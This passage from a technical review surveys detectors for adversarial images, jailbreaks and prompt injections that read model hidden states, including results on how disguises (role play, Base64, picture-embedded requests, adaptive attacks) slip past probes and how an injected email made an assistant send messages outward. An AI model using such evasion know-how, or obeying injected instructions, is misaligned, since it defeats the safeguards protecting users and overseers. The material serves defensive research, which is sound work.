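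Feature squeezing shows how much an operator can learn from a classifier's outputs by also running it on simplified copies of an image. Each copy requires another run, and the method needs the full list of probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide.

### Altered faces

In *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019) took an image's features at 16 points in a face recognition network. At each point, they measured the distance from those features to a representative point for each of 500 people, which gave 8,000 numbers per image. Their best detector was an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence in order, so it could follow how these distances changed from layer to layer.

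They first treated the network as a classifier that picks one of the 500 names. A targeted attack makes it pick a particular wrong person, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong person. The best detector's AUROCs were:

| Attack | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.986 | 0.929 |
| MI-FGSM, a variant of BIM | 0.991 | 0.930 |
| CW | 0.904 | 0.599 |

Untargeted attacks were harder to detect, probably because they usually make the classifier mistake a face for that of the most similar other person. The face's features then need to change less, and they end up closer to those of the person it is mistaken for.

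Real face matchers compare embeddings instead of picking from a list of names, so Massoli and colleagues also altered face images to bring their embeddings close to another person's. About 93% of these images then matched that person, compared with about 4% before the change. The threshold for a match was far more lenient than a border gate's.

They tested detectors on these faces without further training. One version of the LSTM had an AUROC of 0.97 on the targeted faces and about 0.7 on the untargeted ones. A simpler network reached 0.98 on the targeted faces but did slightly worse than guessing on the untargeted ones. The matcher's layers therefore gave strong evidence of impersonations that the matcher accepted based on its match score, even when the attack was new to the detector. The evidence was much weaker when the attacker wasn't trying to imitate a particular person.

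All these tests used digital files. Massoli and colleagues cite work by Sharif and others, who fooled face recognition with patterned glasses frames. The frames make a large, visible change to a small part of the picture, so these tests give little evidence about whether inspecting hidden layers would catch such attacks.

### Tests on vision-language models

Researchers still compare new detectors with the 2018 methods. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) uses both LID and the Mahalanobis distance as baselines. Reading more of a network's internals doesn't necessarily help. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports a comparison on AlexNet, a much older network, with 16 attacks. With five of six standard detectors, the features just before the last layer worked better than the activations of all the hidden layers together. They also beat the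 knowledge matrix, a more elaborate representation that an earlier paper had proposed for this purpose, with an average AUROC of 0.918 versus 0.798 using the best detector for each.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) studied models like CLIP, which label an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a cat". The paper's detector compares the image embedding with many general phrases unrelated to the class names. It summarises the results in 43 numbers, which a small network uses to decide whether the image is adversarial. Some of these numbers measure how much the model's response changes after a slight shift, blur or change of contrast.

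The new detector's AUROC was at least 0.91 for all 45 combinations of dataset, model and attack. When the detector was trained only on PGD, an attack similar to BIM, its AUROC was at least 0.90 on the other four attacks. Confidence alone was much less consistent, so whether the internal signals add anything depends partly on the images. With one model, confidence's AUROC on CW images was 0.70 on CIFAR-10 and 0.63 on STL-10, a similar dataset with larger photos, but almost 1 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes. Confidence beat the new detector in six of the 15 tests on Tiny-ImageNet and in none on the other two datasets.

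Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tried adding groups of measurements one at a time, using PGD images from CIFAR-10. Basic statistics about the phrases gave an AUROC of 0.947. Adding distances from genuine images, calculated the same way as the Mahalanobis distance, raised it only to 0.953. Adding the response to slight changes helped more, raising it to 0.978. This last measurement resembles feature squeezing, but it tracks changes in embeddings and similarities rather than in the final probabilities. It was also slow to compute, and the full detector took 29 milliseconds per image, compared with about 6 for either confidence alone or a Mahalanobis detector.

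### When the attacker knows about the detector

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) notes that many detectors of adversarial images, including some that read hidden layers, later failed against attackers who knew about them.

Developers' own tests had often been more encouraging. Ma and colleagues reported that an informed attacker almost never got past their LID detector, but Tramèr warns that tests like this often use an attack too weak to reveal the worst case. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that their method, feature squeezing, wasn't immune. They found that an informed attacker could beat it on 68% of handwritten digits with no limit on the changes, and on at most 1% under a commonly used limit.

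In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's tests, their own detector's average AUROC fell from about 0.99 to 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10 when the attacker knew about the detector. The Mahalanobis detector scored 0.69 and 0.73, and LID scored about 0.65 on both. These scores are probably upper limits, because a more determined attacker might lower them further.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

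Tramèr proved that these disappointments have a common cause. If computing time doesn't matter, noticing that someone has tampered with an image is nearly as hard as working out what it originally showed.

Here a detector means a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust at distance ε on a genuine image x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2:

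1. Run the detector on the image the system receives, z. If the detector gives a label, use it.
2. If it rejects z, search all the images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

Suppose an attacker changes x into z, which is at most ε/2 away. Every image in the search is within ε/2 of z, so it is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x. The detector is robust at that distance, so any label it gives there is correct. The search always finds a label, because x is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The new classifier therefore always returns the correct label.

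The search makes this classifier impossible to use in practice. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If ε is 8, the search covers changes of up to 4 in either direction, so each value has up to nine options. Checking every combination could mean running the detector 9^3072 times, a number with more than 2,900 digits. However, the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did.

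The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be used to build a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any image that has a neighbour within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently, so it may also reject some genuine images.

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims of 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that researchers had managed to build. The 12 include the Mahalanobis, LID and feature squeezing detectors:

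| Detector | Dataset | Accuracy under attack implied by the detector's results | Best classifier at half the distance, as of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | at least 81% | 59% |
| LID | MNIST | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | at least 67% | 54% |

Either these simple detectors were an accidental breakthrough in classification, or their results didn't hold against the strongest attacks. Tramèr thought the second was much more likely, mainly because most of the tests had used fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector.

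### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't rule out robust detection, and much more robust classifiers would lead to better detectors. The argument for scepticism also assumes that unlimited computing time wouldn't make robust classification much easier. Tramèr cites evidence that the main obstacle is a shortage of training data, but this isn't proven.

Detection can still be useful despite this theorem, which covers only the worst case, in which the attacker finds the best possible change within the limit. A detector can still catch attackers who don't know it exists, and it can tolerate changes twice as large as the corresponding classifier can.

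The theorem applies equally to a probe on hidden layers, a test of the output and a network that takes raw pixels as input, because the proof uses only the detector's final decisions. Hidden layers may still make some attacks easier to spot.

However, the proof needs a genuine starting image and a limit on how far the attacker can move from it. The distance must also obey the triangle inequality, meaning that two steps can't take the attacker farther than their combined length. Tramèr points out that the usual measure for stickers and other adversarial patches, the number of adjacent pixels they cover, doesn't satisfy this rule.

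The theorem doesn't cover spoofs, because a photo of a printed face is a new picture whose pixels may differ greatly from those of any live photo. Spoof detection is also itself a classification task, with "genuine" and "spoof" as the labels, so there is no hidden correct label to recover.

We can define a suitable distance between prompts, such as the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced. The theorem would then apply to an attacker who could make only a few such edits. But someone writing a jailbreak can write a prompt of any length from scratch, and even a one-word edit can turn a harmless request into a harmful one. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether jailbreaks are as hard to detect as adversarial images or easier.

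## How are jailbreaks read from a language model's hidden states?

An attacker can word a jailbreak however they like, but they usually have to include the harmful request in some form for the model to answer it. Detectors that read hidden states look for traces of the request, the wording that disguises it, or both.

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) studied nine kinds of jailbreak. One kind was prompts that users had shared online. GCG and SAA append text that an algorithm has tuned until the model begins its reply with a word like "Sure". AutoDAN and PAIR rewrite the prompt automatically, and AutoDAN often turns it into role play. DrAttack breaks the request into parts for the model to put back together, and Puzzler only hints at the request. The other two translate the request into Zulu or encode it in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols.

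### Why a disguised request should leave a trace

The argument for looking inside the model has three premises:

1. To answer a disguised harmful request, the model has to represent what the request asks for.
2. This representation differs from those of harmless requests.
3. A probe can read the difference even when the model fails to refuse.

There is some direct evidence that models represent the harmfulness of disguised requests. At layer 24 of Mistral-7B, Zhang and colleagues found the main direction in which the hidden states of harmful prompts differed from those of harmless ones, then checked which vocabulary words scored highest along it. For plain harmful requests, these included "caution", "warning" and "disclaimer". Prompts disguised with the GCG and PAIR jailbreak methods gave nearly the same words. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation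 Shift* (2026) reports that jailbroken vision-language models often include safety warnings in their harmful replies, which suggests that they detect the danger and answer anyway.

But a model can start to reply once it has worked out enough of the request to choose the first word. For Base64 prompts, the top words included "decode" as well as "unfortunately", and for Puzzler there were no recognisable warnings. If a model decodes or assembles a request while it writes, the clearest trace may appear in the hidden states of the reply, too late for a detector that runs before the reply starts.

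The objection to the second premise is that hidden states also differ by topic, length and style. If the harmful and harmless training prompts come from different collections, a probe may only learn to tell the collections apart. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that this happened with a probe on an early layer, which separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.866 but harmful prompts from harmless ones with only 0.643. A probe on a middle layer separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933, so hidden states at that depth do seem to differ in a way related to harm.

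The third premise requires recognising harm and refusing to be separate steps. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model could recognise harm and still answer. In its simplified account of how a model decides whether to answer, a prompt's goal determines its benefits and harms, while its framing determines how much weight each one gets. Suppose a request scores +3 for usefulness and −4 for harm, and the model answers if the weighted total is above 0. With equal weights of 1, the total is −1 and the model refuses. If presenting the request as a film script halves the weight on harm, the total becomes +1 and the model answers, although the harm is still represented as −4.

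Zhang and colleagues found something similar in real models. Jailbreaks still activated the direction associated with harm, but they also activated a second direction, whose top words often included "sure" and "yes". When the researchers strengthened the harm direction and weakened the second one, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 61% to 2%. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that these directions affect what the model does.

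However, a disguise that changes the model's decision may also move the hidden state away from the pattern a probe has learned. An attacker who knows about the probe can aim for this. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* all 300 prompts from such an attack got past the middle-layer probe, which had blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests.

### Which layer and which token?

The simplest detector is a linear probe on one layer. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026) gives a typical recipe, for a detector called PRISM that covers ordinary jailbreaks as well as instructions that sound safe but lead to dangerous physical actions:

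1. Run labelled prompts through the frozen model and store the hidden states from every layer.
2. Rescale each number so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data.
3. For each layer, train a logistic regression on four fifths of the data and test it on the rest, rotating until every fifth has served as the test.
4. Keep the layer with the highest average accuracy, and flag a new prompt if its estimated probability is at least 0.5.

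No single layer works best for every model. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) used separate validation data to choose the layers for their detector. For text, they chose the first half of the layers in Gemma-3-4B and Phi-3.5-Vision, but the second half in SmolVLM2. For images, they chose the second half in Gemma-3-4B. According to *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), the most informative layers differ even between prompts given to the same model.

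A detector can fail if it reads the wrong layers. In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on the vision-language model LLaVA, using pictures of harmful text. Its AUROC was 0.83 with the layers they had selected (16 to 29), 0.64 with all layers, and 0.50, no better than guessing, with only the layers they had not selected.

Most detectors read the hidden state of the prompt's last token. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's can reflect the whole prompt. When Azov and colleagues instead averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in text prompts, their detector flagged more than 80% of harmless prompts on both models they tested.

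### Linear or non-linear, and trained on what?

*AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) goes beyond a linear probe by combining a linear signal with support vector machines that can learn curved boundaries, like those in the morph detectors. It trains a separate support vector machine for each layer at each of the first three and last five token positions in the prompt, and keeps the most accurate ones. A random forest, which averages the results of many small decision trees, produces the final classification.

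They also tested a version whose support vector machines were linear. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that still succeeded. MalwareGen asks for malicious code, and PromptInject tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions:

| Model | MalwareGen, linear | MalwareGen, non-linear | PromptInject, linear | PromptInject, non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 61% | 4% | 43% | 41% |
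| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 5% | 18% | 18% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8% | 10% | 29% | 40% |

Curved boundaries made a very large difference in one case and little difference in most others, and they did worse on Gemma. These figures also include the model's own refusals, so they aren't the detector's miss rates. Even without a detector, only 9% of the MalwareGen prompts succeeded on Llama.

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, used small neural networks with 12.6 million parameters as probes on Llama-3.1-8B. They report F1 scores of 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0. F1 is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses), so both false alarms and misses lower it, but it also depends on the share of test prompts that are harmful. The scores differ enough between datasets that the best one alone is not a reliable measure of a probe.

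The choice of training data may matter more than the shape of the boundary. A probe trained on plain harmful requests may miss disguised ones, while a probe trained on known jailbreaks may learn their disguises and then miss new ones or flag harmless role play. PRISM trains on both disguised and physically dangerous instructions, alongside safe ones. Zhang and colleagues found that their detector transferred from one attack to another on Mistral-7B with an accuracy above 84% in most cases. The exception was the Puzzler attack, where the F1 score was below 0.2 when the calibration examples came from other attacks.

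### Similarity to a direction

Other detectors measure how far a hidden state points in a direction associated with harm or refusal. The simplest way to find such a direction is to subtract the average hidden state of harmless prompts from the average for harmful prompts. JBShield uses two directions, one from harmless prompts to harmful ones and another from plain harmful requests to jailbreaks.

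Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with harmless prompts averaging (0, 0), plain harmful requests (2, 0) and jailbreaks (2, 3). The harm direction is then (1, 0) and the jailbreak direction is (0, 1). JBShield subtracts the harmless average from a new prompt's hidden state and calculates the cosine similarity with the harm direction. It then subtracts the harmful average and compares the result with the jailbreak direction. With both thresholds at 0.5, it would treat these prompts as follows:

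| Prompt | Hidden state | Similarity to harm direction | Similarity to jailbreak direction | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (2.2, 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.45 | No |
| Harmless role play | (0, 3) | 0 | 0.83 | No |
| Jailbreak | (2, 3) | 0.55 | 1.00 | Yes |

JBShield doesn't flag the plain harmful request because the model is expected to refuse it on its own. It takes the two measurements at different layers, each chosen because the two groups of prompts differ most there. It calculates the directions and thresholds from just 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful ones and 30 jailbreaks of the kind it is meant to detect.

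Zhang and colleagues tested it on five models with nine attacks, and the average accuracy was 95%. These are the results for five of the attacks:

| Attack | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts shared online | 84% | 82% | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| GCG | 97% | 95% | 99% | 82% | 98% |
| PAIR | 84% | 91% | 98% | 87% | 77% |
| DrAttack | 82% | 99% | 95% | 99% | 97% |
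| Base64 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 97% |

Some false alarm rates were high, which the average does not show. For prompts shared online, the detector on Mistral-7B had 84% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.86. If the test had equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, as Zhang and colleagues say, these two figures imply that it flagged at least a fifth of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, which should be harder to mistake for jailbreaks than harmless requests worded like them.

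HiddenDetect finds its direction from words that signal refusal, without needing examples of jailbreaks. Jiang and colleagues collected words such as "sorry", "unfortunately" and "illegal", and built a vector with a 1 for each of them and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. At each layer, the detector converts the last token's hidden state into a score for every word, as the model does after its final layer, and calculates the cosine similarity between those scores and the refusal vector. If the vocabulary were "sorry", "illegal", "cake" and "sure", the refusal vector would be (1, 1, 0, 0). A layer with word scores of (3, 2, 1, 0) would have a similarity of 0.94, and one with (0, 0, 3, 2) would have 0.

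The detector adds up the similarities over a range of layers. Jiang and colleagues chose the range using only six safe and six unsafe prompts, keeping the layers where the gap between the two groups was larger than at the final layer. On text jailbreaks from the FigStep collection, the detector's AUROC was 0.98 for LLaVA, 0.96 for CogVLM and 0.87 for Qwen-VL.

A detector that relies on a refusal signal may miss successful jailbreaks, because they stop the model from refusing. Jiang and colleagues found that the signal was weaker in jailbreaks than in direct requests, and that it peaked in later layers. The signal also depends on how well the developer trained the model to refuse. When Goren and colleagues used only a refusal direction on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 89% of MalwareGen prompts still succeeded, compared with 91% with no defence. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) cites evidence that language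 models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, which would favour detecting harmfulness instead.

### Patterns across tokens and layers

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, summarised all of a prompt's hidden states instead of picking one token. For each layer, they stacked the hidden states of many prompts into a three-dimensional block of numbers, indexed by prompt n, token position t and place in the hidden state d. They then approximated the block with 20 patterns:

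x(n, t, d) ≈ Σᵣ a(n, r) · b(t, r) · c(d, r)

Here b describes where in the prompt pattern r occurs, c describes which numbers in the hidden state it involves, and a describes how strongly each prompt shows it. A small classifier uses each prompt's 20 values of a to decide whether the prompt is a jailbreak. Repeating this for each layer shows how well jailbreaks can be detected at each one.

Kadali and Papalexakis report consistently high F1 scores on eight models, with jailbreaks becoming distinguishable within the first few layers. The models included GPT-J, which has had no safety training, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B modified to remove its tendency to refuse. The difference in hidden states therefore can't depend entirely on safety training. This also makes it less clear that the classifier is detecting the model's recognition of harm, since any language model would represent the unusual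 style of a prompt that tells it to play a character with no morals.

They also used the classifiers to block jailbreaks. On the Llama model that no longer refused, they skipped every layer where the estimated probability of a jailbreak was above 0.7. This blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the replies to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. The 78% is the share of jailbreaks blocked, not detected, and it counts garbled replies as blocked. The jailbreaks were mostly role play and instructions to ignore safety rules, and included no optimised attacks such as GCG or PAIR.

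Another approach is to follow a measurement from layer to layer. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty about the next token. Its detector converts intermediate hidden states into probabilities for the next token and calculates their entropy, which is low if one token is much more likely than the rest and high if many are about equally likely. The detector computes a score from the pattern of entropies across the prompt at several layers. This requires only one pass through the model and no generated reply, so the detector can't determine whether a jailbreak would have worked.

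### Separating the goal from the framing

Farzam and colleagues tried to split a hidden state into a prompt's goal (what is requested) and its framing (how it is requested). They used GPT-4.1 to rewrite prompts so that some shared a goal but differed in framing, and others shared a framing but differed in goal. Including the plain requests, this gave 6,269 prompts. They then trained two small networks on a frozen model's hidden states, one to produce a goal vector and the other a framing vector. Training pulls together the goal vectors of prompts that share a goal and the framing vectors of prompts that share a framing, and it penalizes overlap between the two kinds of vector. A third network is trained to reconstruct the original hidden state from both vectors, which discourages the first two from discarding information.

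FrameShield uses only the framing vector and flags prompts for which it is unusual. It learns how framing varies in about 1,200 harmless prompts, rescales the vector so that each direction has the same spread, and sets aside the directions that account for 80% of the normal variation. The score is the squared length of what remains. For example, if a new prompt has rescaled values of (4, 2, 3) and only the first direction is set aside, the score is 2² + 3² = 13. With two remaining directions and bell-shaped data, a threshold of about 6 would flag 5% of harmless prompts, which is FrameShield's target rate. FrameShield would therefore flag this prompt.

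On the researchers' own prompts, the version of FrameShield that selects its layer was 74% to 94% accurate across eight models. JBShield was 59% to 75% accurate on the same prompts, compared with 95% in its developers' tests. The comparison may favour FrameShield, whose networks were trained on the same collection, but it also shows that JBShield's accuracy varies widely between tests.

Framing and goal were only partly separated. In Llama-3-8B, differences in framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing vector, and differences in goal explained 18%. Farzam and colleagues wanted some overlap, because not every goal fits every framing, but FrameShield evidently relies on a mixture of the two. If it relied on framing alone, it could not distinguish a burglar's request for a film script from a screenwriter's.

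### What the final token misses

Doda tested whether a probe that knows a harmful request when it sees one still detects it in disguise. The probes followed the design of SafeSwitch, a safety system in which a probe on the last token of the prompt decides whether to activate a second stage that can refuse. Doda trained them on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on new harmful requests, both plain and wrapped in jailbreak templates. The probes caught about 95% of the plain requests on all three models. The wrapped versions of the same requests were harder:

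| What the detector used | Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | Jailbreaks caught | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Last token | False alarm rate | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Highest score at any token | Jailbreaks caught | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Highest score at any token | False alarm rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trajectory over the prompt | Jailbreaks caught | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
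| Trajectory over the prompt | False alarm rate | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

The false alarm rates are for XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Lowering the last-token probe's threshold would catch more jailbreaks but raise these rates further.

A larger probe didn't solve the problem. The probes first reduce the hidden state to 64 numbers. Increasing this to 1,024 raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 72% to 78% on Llama, but lowered it from 64% to 56% on OLMo. According to Doda, the probes miss jailbreaks because the template moves the last hidden state in a direction they barely use. Only 2% to 4% of the squared distance between the average harmless training prompt and the average missed jailbreak lay in the directions that the probe's first layer uses, compared with 9% to 13% for plain harmful prompts.

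Doda then ran the same probe on earlier tokens. When a missed jailbreak contained the original request word for word, the probe always gave a high score somewhere within the request. On Llama, this score averaged 0.998, but the average fell to 0.174 by the last token. Doda concludes that the evidence was visible earlier and then faded.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a high score followed by a drop doesn't distinguish a missed jailbreak from a harmless question. On Llama, the harmless XSTest prompts also had an average highest score of 0.998 and an average final score of 0.229, which is why taking the maximum flags everything. The probe was trained only on last tokens, so its scores on other tokens may mean little. Kramár and colleagues' probes for Gemini also use the highest-scoring tokens, so this approach may still work for a probe designed for it. Doda could also locate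 the request in only 35% to 55% of the missed jailbreaks, and the rest remain unexplained.

The trajectory model is more convincing because it looks at the hidden states themselves. It reduces each token's hidden state to 64 numbers and fits two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. Each treats a prompt as a sequence that switches between two unobserved states, with a typical range of values in each state. The score for a prompt of T tokens is

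(log-probability under the harmful model − log-probability under the harmless model) / T

For example, a 100-token prompt with log-probabilities of −5,000 and −5,040 has a score of 0.4, which suggests the prompt is harmful. Without training on any jailbreaks, this model caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the last-token probe had missed on Llama, 106 of 118 on Mistral and 310 of 328 on OLMo.

Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector. Longer prompts tended to score higher in most of the tests, and a jailbreak template adds a lot of text, so some of the improvement could come from length or style. Doda leaves tests that control for length to future work.

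### Harmful requests in pictures

Attackers can hide a harmful request in an image when the target is a vision-language model. FigStep writes the request in a picture, for instance as the title of an empty numbered list, and uses the accompanying text to ask the model to fill in the steps. A filter that reads only the text would miss the request. Other attacks use generated pictures of the harmful subject or change pixels slightly, as in adversarial images.

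Jiang and colleagues found that refusal signals peaked even later in the network when a jailbreak included a generated picture. They suggest that the model first has to combine the picture with the text, which leaves fewer layers in which to react. HiddenDetect's AUROC on FigStep pictures was 0.85 for LLaVA, 0.82 for CogVLM and 0.76 for Qwen-VL, all lower than on the text versions.

SALLIE, a more recent attempt by Azov and colleagues, stores the last-token hidden states of about 65,000 labelled examples, including text and pictures. For a new input, it finds the most similar examples at each layer and calculates what share of them are attacks. If four of the five most similar examples are attacks, that layer's score is 0.8. SALLIE then averages the scores over a range of layers.

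SALLIE's results varied widely between models. With Phi-3.5-Vision, it caught all 646 visual attacks, which included FigStep jailbreaks and prompt injections, but also flagged 11% of harmless pictures. With Gemma-3-4B, it flagged no harmless pictures but missed 24% of the FigStep attacks. With SmolVLM2, it missed all the FigStep attacks. GPT-4.1 mini, which judged the inputs directly, missed 33% of the FigStep attacks and flagged 0.2% of harmless pictures.

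HiddenDetect also missed every FigStep attack in this comparison, despite its respectable AUROC in Jiang and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that Azov and colleagues set its threshold to allow almost no false alarms on their validation data.

SALLIE also had a problem with thresholds. Its 11% false alarm rate on Phi-3.5-Vision came from a threshold that had produced at most 0.1% on the validation data. Another version used a different set of layers and neighbours, chosen to suit both Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5, and adjusted only the threshold for each model. When tested on pictures with Phi-3.5-Vision, this version had an F1 score of 0.99 and no false alarms. The harmless pictures came from collections of visual questions, so these tests don't show how often SALLIE would flag an innocent photo of a written list.

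## Can comparing activations before and after reading a document reveal hidden instructions?

A prompt injection can contain a harmless request. Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a web page, but the page contains an instruction to write a Python function instead. If the model writes the function, this counts as a successful attack only because the instruction came from the page and not from the user. The reply is competent and harmless, so a text classifier that checks replies for harm wouldn't flag it.

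A reply that follows a hidden instruction can still be on topic. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in documents, ordering the model to give a particular wrong answer to the user's question. Detecting this from the output would require knowing the right answer. If the model is an agent, meaning that it acts through tools such as email, the attack may make it send a short, ordinary-looking message to an outsider.

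### Subtracting the user's request

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, looked for signs that the model had taken on a second task, which they call task drift. Their detector, TaskTracker, works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the user's request, and record the last token's hidden state, h_request.
2. Give it the request and the document together, and record the last token's hidden state again, h_full.
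3. Subtract the first from the second to get d = h_full − h_request.
4. Pass d to a logistic regression trained on clean and poisoned documents.

Both times, the model receives the text in a template with an instruction to list every request it is about to carry out. The detector needs only the hidden state just before the list would begin, so the model never writes the list. Abdelnabi and colleagues also tried having models write it out, but the models often gave vague answers or made up tasks.

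Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, one for the topic of the text and one for how many tasks the model has to do:

| User's request | Document | State after the request | State after the document | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | Clean | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |
| One task | One injected task | (0, 1) | (3, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Two tasks | Clean | (0, 2) | (3, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Two tasks | One injected task | (0, 2) | (3, 3) | (3, 1) |

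The second and third rows end in the same state, (3, 2), although only one of them contains an attack. The change in state from before to after reading the document distinguishes them. A real model probably has no single number that counts tasks.

For a linear probe, w·(h_full − h_request) equals w·h_full − w·h_request, so subtracting the activation before the document from the one after it is the same as probing the final activation alone and adjusting the threshold for each request. Subtracting should help most when users' requests vary a lot and hardly at all when they are alike.

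### The first results

Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probes on 418,110 clean examples and the same number of poisoned ones. The documents were short encyclopaedia paragraphs, and the injected tasks were ordinary ones such as trivia questions and translation. The injected tasks in the test set were coding requests, harmful questions and jailbreaks, all kinds that were absent from training. On each of six models, with roughly 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters, the probe on the best layer had an AUROC between 0.994 and 0.999.

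The clean test documents came from a different collection than most of the poisoned ones, so the two groups differed in more than the injection. A stricter test on the smallest model used the same questions in both groups. In the poisoned documents, the question was an instruction to the model, while in the clean ones it was part of the text, as in "you may be wondering", and was followed by the answer. The AUROC was 0.58 at layer 7 but 0.997 at layer 23, so the deeper layers distinguished a question put to the model from one that the text answers. However, all the injections in this test began with nearly the same words, which made them easier to spot.

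TaskTracker also did well against two text classifiers, Meta's Prompt Guard and Microsoft's Prompt Shields. These are the AUROCs on the main test set and on a harder private one, which included very long documents, several languages and subtler injections:

| Detector | Main test set | Private test set |
|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | 0.996 | 0.934 |
| TaskTracker, retrained on similar data | – | 0.989 |
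| Prompt Shields | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.974 | 0.728 |

Prompt Shields had already trained on data like the private set, and TaskTracker overtook it there only after doing the same.

### The request as a reference photo

TaskTracker has the same structure as differential morph detection. Both classify the difference between the representations of a suspect input and a trusted one, which is a live photo in morph detection and the user's request in TaskTracker. A second version of TaskTracker is trained with the triplet loss, a method taken from the face matcher FaceNet. Training pulls the model's activations after the request towards those after a clean document, as if they were two photos of one person, and pushes those after a poisoned document away. A large distance then suggests an injection.

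A live photo is a much more specific reference for checking a passport photo than a user's request is for checking a document. A genuine passport photo should show the same person as the live photo, so any trace of a second identity is suspicious. A request to summarise a document fixes the model's task, but the document may contain almost anything, including questions and orders meant for someone else.

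Abdelnabi and colleagues tested this with 1,000 harmless logs of conversations between people and ChatGPT, which are full of requests. The user asked the model to summarise each log. On Mixtral 8x7B, the average distance was 0.55 for ordinary clean documents and 1.57 for poisoned ones. For the chat logs it was 1.15, closer to the poisoned documents. When the user also emphatically told the model not to follow any instructions in the log, the distance fell to 0.54.

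They concluded that the distance reflects which instructions the model is likely to follow. If so, some of the apparent false alarms on chat logs pointed to a real weakness. But they also found similar distances for injected tasks the model carried out and those it didn't, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

### A contest with human attackers

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the strongest test of TaskTracker, a public contest to write emails that would make an AI assistant send a message to an outside address. The 839 participants knew in general terms how each defence worked. In one successful email, "Nate" asked a friend to send a confirmation and promised pizza and beer in return.

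After the contest, the organisers ran the detectors on every attack that had made the assistant use its email tool:

| Detector | Attacks caught, first phase | Attacks caught, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, older version | 60% | 43% |
| Text classifier, newer version | 68% | 49% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 14B | 76% | 90% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-4 14B | 88% | 99.8% |
| Language model asked to flag injections | 99% | 97% |

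TaskTracker caught far more attacks than the text classifier, but a language model that read the emails did even better in the first phase. The language model was also the hardest to beat in the contest itself, where successful teams needed an average of 506 attempts against it, 159 against TaskTracker and 89 against the text classifier. The language model takes much more compute to run than a probe.

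One of the two assistants ran on GPT-4o-mini, whose hidden states are not public, so TaskTracker used the hidden states of an open Phi model given the same emails. Part of TaskTracker's success therefore came from inspecting a different model from the one under attack.

Work emails often contain legitimate instructions, such as "please send the report". On 1,000 emails from the energy company Enron, TaskTracker's false alarm rate was 4.0% with Phi-3 and 5.7% with Phi-4. The language model flagged 5.0% of the emails and the text classifier flagged none. The text classifier may therefore have missed so many attacks partly because its threshold was stricter.

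### Does the detector need a reference?

Zou and colleagues' detector, PIShield, leaves out the user's request. It gives Llama-3.1-8B only the document and uses a linear probe on the last token's hidden state to test whether the document contains an instruction. They compared it with other detectors on the same data, using fixed thresholds:

| Detector | False alarms, short documents | False alarms, long documents | Attacks missed |
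|---|---|---|---|
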